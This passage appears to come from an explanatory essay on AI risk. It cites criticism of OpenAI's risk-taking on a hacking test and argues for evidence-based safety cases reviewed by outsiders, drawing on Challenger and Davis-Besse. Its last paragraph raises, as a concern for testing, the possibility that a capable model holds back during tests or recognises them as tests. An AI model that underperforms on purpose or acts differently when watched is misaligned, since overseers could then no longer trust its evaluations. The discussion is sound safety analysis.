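These incidents matter even to people who reject the argument about extinction. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls OpenAI negligent for the risks it took to do well on a hacking test. He compares its conduct to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would last long enough to win a navigation contest. In his view, the lesson of past accidents applies to ordinary carelessness with powerful software, whether or not superintelligence is possible.

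### Safety cases

One way to guard against such carelessness is to require a safety case before anyone releases a more capable AI. A safety case is a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, whereas the engineers who wanted to wait bore it on the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

A safety case can still fail if reviewers accept a poor argument. NASA had a written case for flying without a backup seal, and the operator of Davis-Besse used a risk assessment to delay the inspection that eventually found a hole in its reactor. Outside reviewers with the power to reject a safety case would help, since a company that judges its own has a reason to find it convincing.

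Evidence of safety also gets harder to collect as models improve. While a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, developers can argue that it is safe for that reason, and they can test this fairly directly by asking it to try, provided it does not hold back. Once it is strong enough, they have to argue that it will not try or that other defences would stop it. Much of their evidence would then come from tests that the model may recognise as tests, and from defences that have never faced an AI that capable.
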